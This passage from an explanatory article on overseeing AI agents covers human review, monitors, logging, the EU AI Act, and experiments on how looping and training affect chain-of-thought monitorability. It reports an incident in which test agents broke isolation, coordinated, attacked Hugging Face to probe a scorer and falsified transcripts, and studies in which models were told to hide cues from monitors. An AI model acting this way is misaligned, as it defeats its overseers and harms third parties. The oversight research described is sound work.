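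It also matters whether the employee approves whole plans or single actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests for single actions. They may look at plans more carefully, or plans may give them more to disagree with. Mitchell and colleagues recommend grouping related actions so that a person can judge them together. They also suggest that reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's, which makes them less likely to adopt its view. This takes longer, and there is early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI.

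The shop can measure whether its reviewers are paying attention by planting cases with known errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries. The results are imprecise when there are few planted cases. An employee who catches 12 of 20 planted errors may have a true catch rate anywhere from about 36% to 81%. Canaries are also a form of workplace surveillance, and employees may learn to look mainly for the planted errors. Breaks and rotation between tasks avoid that problem but take up working time.

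Automated monitors can check far more actions than people can. Anthropic's monitor blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the company's experiment, but the programmer Simon Willison points out that this still leaves 11% unblocked.

Nowaczyk recommends logging every plan, tool argument and result, along with the versions of the model, tools and policies in use, so that engineers can replay a case. Because the model's choices are partly random, the log must contain its outputs as well as its inputs. The shop has to pay for storage, protect the customer data in the logs, and keep the logs where the agent can't alter them. Someone also has to be able to find the relevant part.

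### What the Hugging Face records revealed

An attack in July 2026 tested how much investigators can learn from an agent's records. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data and employs Mitchell and Ghosh. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on a message board they improvised.

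METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs events that the agents' final test answers could not have revealed. The agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, started the board on 8 July and the attack on 11 July. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The investigators could also trace who had assigned work to whom. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received tasks that originated with a single coordinating agent.

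The records had gaps, and about 7% of the transcripts were false in places because agents had found a way to run a different command from the one displayed. The transcripts were also so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they say were often unreliable. The investigators used roughly $400,000 in computing credits. Even then, they at first thought the label "PHASEONE" meant a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

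OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its main findings. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Good records made it possible to explain the attack afterwards, but preventing it would have required someone to act on those signs.

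### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to monitor the system for anomalies, interpret its outputs correctly and stay aware that they may rely on them too much. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to intervene in the system's operation or stop it. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

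These duties don't apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The shop's refund agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but an agent that rejected job applications could.

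Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of dangerous actions that reviewers must catch or require a person to approve every step. Mitchell and colleagues object that governance frameworks of this kind list what overseers must be able to do but include little about whether they realistically can at each decision. A provider could give a reviewer a stop button, a clear display and a warning about overreliance, and the reviewer might still approve most of the dangerous actions. The provider would have to test the reviewer and the system together, at the pace and volume of real use, to find out whether this happens.

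## Separating the effects of architecture, training and tooling

A provider that tests its system and its reviewers together may find that dangerous actions get through. It could build a network that does less reasoning that nobody reads, train the existing network differently, or change only the software around it. The first option can cost millions of times more than the last, so the provider needs to know whether the architecture, the training or the software is responsible.

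### Changing one factor at a time

Researchers can separate the three effects by varying one factor and holding the other two fixed. Tooling is the easiest to isolate, because anyone with access to a model can run the same weights in two runtimes. To isolate training, a developer trains two copies of one architecture on different data or rewards and tests both in the same runtime. Architecture is harder to isolate, because weights learned for one design usually don't fit another, so the developer has to train both networks from scratch and decide what counts as equal training. It could mean training on the same text or training to the same average error, and the developer may not be able to match both, because one network may need more text than the other to reach the same error.

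The effect of one factor can also depend on another. In OpenAI's simulated offices, the written approval policy lowered unauthorised transactions by 30.6 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol but by 2.5 points for GPT-6 Astra. An overseer who introduced the policy and the newer model together would have seen the rate fall from 38.0% to 4.3%, and could have credited about nine tenths of the fall to either the policy or the model.

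That experiment separates tooling from the model, but it can't separate architecture from training, because Sol and Astra may differ in both, as may almost any two released products. OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models. Perplexity is the exponential of a model's average error in predicting the next token, so a model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of this curve is partly a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it had little held-out text to measure on. If the curve is roughly right, though, anyone comparing OpenAI's recent models is also comparing very different pre-training.

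A developer deciding what to build next needs to separate the effects of architecture, training and tooling, but a shop choosing between two suppliers doesn't, since it will get all three together from either one.

### More loops with the same weights

Looped models avoid the problem of retraining, because in some of them an operator can change the number of loops without changing a single weight. If *L*fixed layers run once and *L*loop layers run *T* times for each token, the effective number of layers is

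*L*eff = *L*fixed + *T* · *L*loop

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* uses this to test whether extra unread computation makes written reasoning less informative. The researchers chose Ouro, a family of small models from ByteDance, because it was the only open family they knew of that could reason well and let them vary the loop count. The version with 1.4 billion weights loops all of its 24 layers four times by default, which gives 96 effective layers. Eight loops give 192. For the version with 2.6 billion weights, going from four loops to eight raises the number of effective layers from 192 to 384.

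The models answered questions from eight sets. In five of them, the cue was the correct answer, presented in the prompt as the user's guess. In the other three, it was a condition the model should take into account. The researchers ran the cue test four times on each question and kept only questions on which the cue helped at all three loop counts, so that every setting was tested on the same questions. The table gives the monitorability scores, in percent, when the prompt included an instruction to conceal the cue and the monitor saw only the reasoning.

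| Task | 1.4B, 4 loops | 6 loops | 8 loops | 2.6B, 4 loops | 6 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9 | 65.2 | 41.8 | 73.6 | 79.3 | 57.9 |
| Science | 40.8 | 33.3 | 23.6 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 43.8 |
| Engineering | 54.4 | 47.6 | 43.6 | 47.1 | 50.8 | 43.1 |
| Health | 39.4 | 54.7 | 59.3 | 39.3 | 38.0 | 32.9 |
| Safety | 10.0 | 7.9 | 9.0 | 19.7 | 15.2 | 19.7 |
| Knowledge | 92.2 | 93.2 | 89.1 | 93.9 | 95.9 | 92.0 |
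| Preference | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 95.8 | 96.6 | 97.2 |
| Law | 93.2 | 94.5 | 94.6 | 92.8 | 92.0 | 90.3 |

In the smaller model, scores fell steadily on logic, science and engineering. Most of the other scores changed little, but the health score rose by 20 points, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that loops hide reasoning. The larger model's scores on the three affected tasks rose at six loops and fell below their starting point only at eight. Scores on those tasks were also lower at eight loops than at four when a second instruction warned the model that a monitor was checking whether the guess had influenced it.

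When the models were not told to hide the cue, their average scores across all eight tasks barely changed. Both models' science scores still fell by about 16 points, so the instruction to hide the cue can't fully explain the drop in science.

The share of correct answers stayed about the same as the loop count rose, so the change in monitorability doesn't appear to come from the models becoming weaker. Writing less doesn't appear to explain it either. Across 32 combinations of task, model and instruction, the change in monitorability was not significantly correlated with the change in accuracy or the change in length.

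On the logic task, the smaller model's accuracy is evidence against the more innocent explanation that the deeper model no longer needed the guess. At eight loops, the smaller model solved 13% of the puzzles without the guess and 49% with the guess and the instruction to hide it. At least 36 of those 49 percentage points, or 73% of the correct answers, therefore depended on the prompt containing the answer.

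The researchers also read individual responses. In one puzzle, the model had to match five students to the chapters they had written, and the prompt included a warning about the monitor. At four loops, the model's reasoning openly worked towards the user's guess and contained 22 passages about that guess. At six loops, there were 6 such passages, and the model treated the guess as a check on its own work. At eight loops, there were none, and the model gave the same answer. A single puzzle that the researchers picked can't show how common this is, but it illustrates how the written reasoning can change as the score falls.

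The monitor's score fell less when it was given the final answer as well as the reasoning. With both, its score for the smaller model on the logic task under the first instruction fell only to 59.7% at eight loops. Final answers alone were a poor substitute for the reasoning. On the law task, without any instruction to hide, the monitor's score from answers alone fell from 93.5% to 31.8% as the number of loops doubled, while its score from the reasoning stayed near 100%.

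This is the best-controlled evidence so far that architecture affects inspection, but it comes from one family of small models. Eight loops is also twice Ouro's default, and a model trained at that depth from the start might use the extra passes differently. With four runs per question, some apparent effects could be due to chance, although requiring an effect at all three depths removes some false positives.

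Other researchers have approached loops through post-training. In a September 2026 post, Kuhn, evhu and Westover report that deep recurrent models were less robustly monitorable through their chain of thought than normal reasoning models in one setting. Their result agrees with the Ouro result on the direction of the effect, but neither provides a figure that an overseer could apply to a large commercial model.

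The Ouro researchers also compared Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs 22 layers twice, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. Without instructions to hide the cue, Nanbeige's average score was 81.4%, while the others scored between 66.1% and 76.9%. Under direct instructions to hide it, Nanbeige scored 78.8%, and the others scored between 66.2% and 79.3%. Looped models are therefore not always harder to monitor. But this comparison was less well controlled than the first, because the seven models also differ in their data, training and ability. Nanbeige's loops may have lowered its score while something else raised it.

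An overseer might try to read the loops directly by putting a probe on the activations after each pass. Fatima tried this in *When Depth Adds Nothing*, using a tiny looped model with 2.3 million weights that she trained by reinforcement learning on a task whose input leaked information about the reward. The probes separated the cases perfectly at every loop depth, but so did probes on the model before that training and probes that saw only the input. A single bit recording whether the leak was present did almost as well. These controls showed that the probes had found something already in the input, so their perfect scores were not evidence about what the loops had computed.

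### What made GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor?

Outsiders can't change GPT-6 Astra's loop count, so they have had to argue about it from indirect evidence. Shortly before the release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model's performance and would also make less of its thinking visible. The technique was recurrent depth, also called looping layers.

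OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the computation graphs in current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. According to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, he wanted to prevent confused reporting from starting a race to build models that nobody can monitor.

Astral Codex Ten explains the reply with a four-layer network whose middle two layers run three times. Information passes through 1 + 3 · 2 + 1 = 8 layers, so the network can do about as much sequential computation between readable tokens as an ordinary eight-layer network. Developers had been adding layers for years without protest, from 48 in GPT-2 to 96 in GPT-3. On this view, only the length of the path between readable tokens matters, whether developers extend it with loops or with new layers.

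That is a good answer to the claim that any loop makes a model unreadable, but it is less reassuring about the size of the effect. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's number of layers, so outsiders can't check the ratio, and opaque serial depth depends on the counting rules. Going from four loops to eight also doubles Ouro's depth, and on the logic task that cut the smaller model's score nearly in half. The two cases aren't equivalent, because Astra was trained with its loops in place and is far more capable, but Ouro's result shows that doubling the depth isn't automatically safe.

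Critics worry more about Astra's successors, since a developer that already loops its layers could loop them more. Astral Codex Ten gives some reasons why OpenAI hasn't gone much further. A looped layer reuses the same knowledge, so it helps less than a new layer would. Every extra pass also uses computation that could have gone to more written reasoning. Nobody yet knows how to train a model to reason at length without words, because models learn to reason in text partly from text that people wrote. These are limits of efficiency and technique rather than safeguards for oversight, and they may change.

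The number of loops may also be the wrong measure. According to *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, in the looped variant whose depth grows with the length of the text, the written tokens could be filler that gives a hidden calculation more time. A company could still truthfully report a small loop count for such a model. Pachocki's figure would rule out such a hidden calculation in Astra only if it covers the whole path between readable tokens.

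The main rival explanation is that more capable models need to write out less reasoning because they make fewer mistakes and go back over their work less often. According to 华尔街见闻, Raschka (2026) concludes in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* that the loops have nothing to do with hidden reasoning. He points out that GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, yet nobody calls Sol less interpretable for that reason.

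The absence of complaints about Sol is weak evidence, since models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor on OpenAI's own suite. Length can't fully explain the drop in monitorability, because Astra's reasoning also revealed less than Sol's at most lengths when the two were matched for length. Tomek Korbak, who worked on monitorability at OpenAI, attributed the drop to "a jump in intelligence" in general, rather than to changes in the architecture or to training that directly targeted the reasoning text.

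The LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that ability explains much of the decline but argues that it can't explain all of it, because the drop was larger than earlier trends implied. By the post's estimate, Astra's general ability should have let it solve mathematics problems of 5 to 9 minutes without written reasoning, but the measured figure was about 30 minutes (about 40 in AISI's later report). AISI warned that the estimate might be too high because some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data.

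According to the post, the losses were also concentrated in tests of sabotage, destructive actions and health questions, where a model might have reason to conceal something. The post acknowledges that those tests may also need less written reasoning than the others, which would produce the same pattern without any concealment. Another possible cause is the pre-training text, which may now contain many descriptions of laboratories reading their models' reasoning.

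OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), co-written by Pachocki, gave some support to several of these explanations. It studied how well models do without written reasoning and how well they control what they write, both indirect signs of monitorability. Lower perplexity in the base model and some architectural changes improved performance without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase models' control over what they write. Инк, a Russian business magazine, reports that the study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and also mentions the wish to save computation as a cause.

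This makes it hard to argue that architecture plays no part in general. It is still unclear how much it contributed in Astra, because both measures are imperfect proxies. In some tests, according to Инк, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. OpenAI's March study had found that reinforcement learning had the opposite effect, but it used a small open model and, as The Decoder reported, one kind of reward. Both findings may therefore be correct for the kinds of training studied.

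OpenAI could help isolate the effect of the loops by training two smaller versions of Astra, one with loops and one without, on the same data and rewards. It could then compare how much their reasoning reveals at equal ability and equal length. If the looped version revealed less, ability alone would be a less likely explanation. If both revealed the same amount, critics would have to look for the cause in the training data or the reinforcement learning.

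### Training for readable circuits and readable reasoning

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) asked whether training can make a network's internal computation easier to follow. In an ordinary transformer, nearly every neuron connects to many others, which makes it hard to isolate the part that does a particular job. The team trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be exactly zero. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in a thousand remained. Training, not a preset design, determined which weights remained.

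The researchers then gave each network simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as many parts of the network as they could while keeping the error below a fixed level. The remaining parts and their connections formed the circuit for that task. When sparse and ordinary networks had a similar pre-training loss, the circuits in the sparse networks were about 16 times smaller.

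The circuit for quotation marks was small enough to describe in full. In the first layer, one neuron detects that the opening mark is a quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. Later in the network, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where the network predicts the matching mark. The circuit still worked when the researchers removed the rest of the network, and the network failed at the task when they removed the circuit's few connections. This explanation therefore passes the kind of intervention test that many interpretations of ordinary networks fail.

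For a network of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Sparse networks need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability. A larger sparse network can have both smaller circuits and better predictions, but the researchers had not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Comparing sparse and ordinary networks with the same loss doesn't hold size fixed, because the sparse network has to be larger to reach that loss.

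The experiment shows that the connections in ordinary networks are tangled partly because of how developers train them. Its model is no use to the shop, since it can only finish short pieces of Python. But a supplier might one day train a small readable model for a narrow decision, such as whether the return period has expired, and use an ordinary model for the correspondence.

Training can also target the written reasoning. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its own output. Their measure is mutual information, which for reasoning *C* and output *Y* is

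*I*(*C*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *C*)

*H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone reads the reasoning, and *H*(*Y* | *C*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose the refund agent pays half of all doubtful claims, so each decision carries one bit of uncertainty. If a reader can use the reasoning to predict both payments and refusals with 90% accuracy, about 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning has provided about 0.53 bits of information.

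The method uses no labels or monitor, so the model has no specific monitor to learn to evade. It improved monitorability in all three tested models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one through compression, one through training against a monitor and one through fine-tuning on artificial documents. In models without this problem, the training helped monitors and probes predict unsafe responses.

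However, reasoning that predicts a decision may leave out its cause. For example, the refund agent may write about a faulty seal when it made its decision because the customer mentioned a lawyer. Such reasoning could earn a high reward under this objective. After such training, an overseer would want the cue tests repeated with cues that the model has a reason to omit from its reasoning.

Penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning can teach it to hide a problem without removing it, although *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* notes that earlier experiments gave inconsistent results.

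Training also affects how well an overseer can predict a system. The fine-tuning on insecure code, which produced broad misbehaviour, is particularly clear evidence because the comparison models had the same architecture and answered the same questions. The closest equivalent for controllability is a proof that two simple learners, whose learning rules differ in one term, respond differently to interruptions. Nobody has shown that this result carries over to language models.

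### The same model in two runtimes

Tooling can greatly change a model's score on a benchmark. ARC-AGI-3 is the ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports that the same model scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard runtime and 99.9% in one that uses features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context.

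Managing the context means deciding what stays in the model's input as the record of a long task grows. A runtime may keep everything until the input is full, drop the oldest steps or replace them with a summary. In a puzzle whose rules the player has to discover, losing an early observation can force the player to discover the same rule twice. Two runs with the same weights differed by 37.2 points, so the difference can't be due to architecture or training alone.

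Raschka gives 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but these scores alone don't show how much of the 92.1-point difference comes from the model and how much from the runtime. If Sol's score came from the standard runtime, the change of model accounts for 54.9 points and the change of runtime for 37.2. If Sol, like Astra, used OpenAI's features, the change of model accounts for the whole difference.

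The foundation treats the standard runtime as the fair basis for comparing models. Raschka agrees about shared runtimes in general but adds that developers usually train a model with one main runtime in mind, so tests in a shared one may underestimate what the model can do. Part of the gain from OpenAI's runtime may therefore come from training that prepared Astra to use it. The same features might help another company's model much less, and finding out would require testing several models in both runtimes.

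The right runtime for testing depends on what the overseer wants to predict. A shop that wants to know how its refund agent will handle long complaints should test it in the shop's own runtime, with its own rules for what the agent forgets. If that runtime drops the record of an earlier payment, the agent may pay the same customer twice, even if the model did well in other runtimes. Someone who wants to know the most a model could do when other people use it should test it in the strongest runtime available and expect a better one to appear later. In both cases, a prediction such as "Astra will fail at this task" is incomplete unless it specifies the runtime.

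Old tooling can also make a new model perform worse. Raschka relays advice to delete or rewrite some of the instruction files programmers have accumulated for their agents, since newer models may do worse with guidance they no longer need. The advice doesn't come from an experiment, but a shop could test it in an afternoon by running the same hundred complaints with and without its old instructions. Both runs should keep the payment limits, and the shop should count wrong payments as well as completed cases.

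### Which factor affects which property

In the table below, "shown by experiment" means researchers changed one factor, held the other two at least roughly fixed and saw a change in the property. "Suggested" means the support is a proof, an argument or a less controlled comparison. The experiments cover particular models and tasks, so effect sizes may be very different for others.

| | Architecture | Training | Tooling |
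|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectable | Shown by experiment: doubling the loops in a small model made its reasoning less revealing on three of eight tasks | Shown by experiment: forcing most weights to zero gave circuits about 16 times smaller at similar loss | Shown by experiment: monitors usually caught more when they could read the same model's reasoning as well as its actions |
| Predictable | Unknown: no controlled comparison has measured how architecture changes the error of an overseer's forecasts | Shown by experiment: fine-tuning on insecure code caused misbehaviour on unrelated questions | Shown by experiment: the same model scored 62.7% and 99.9% in two runtimes |
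| Controllable | Suggested: a network that learns perception, memory and action together may leave fewer points at which to block a decision | Suggested: a proof for simple learners ties the response to interruptions to the learning rule | Shown by experiment: a written approval policy reduced unauthorised transactions, by much more in one model than in the other |
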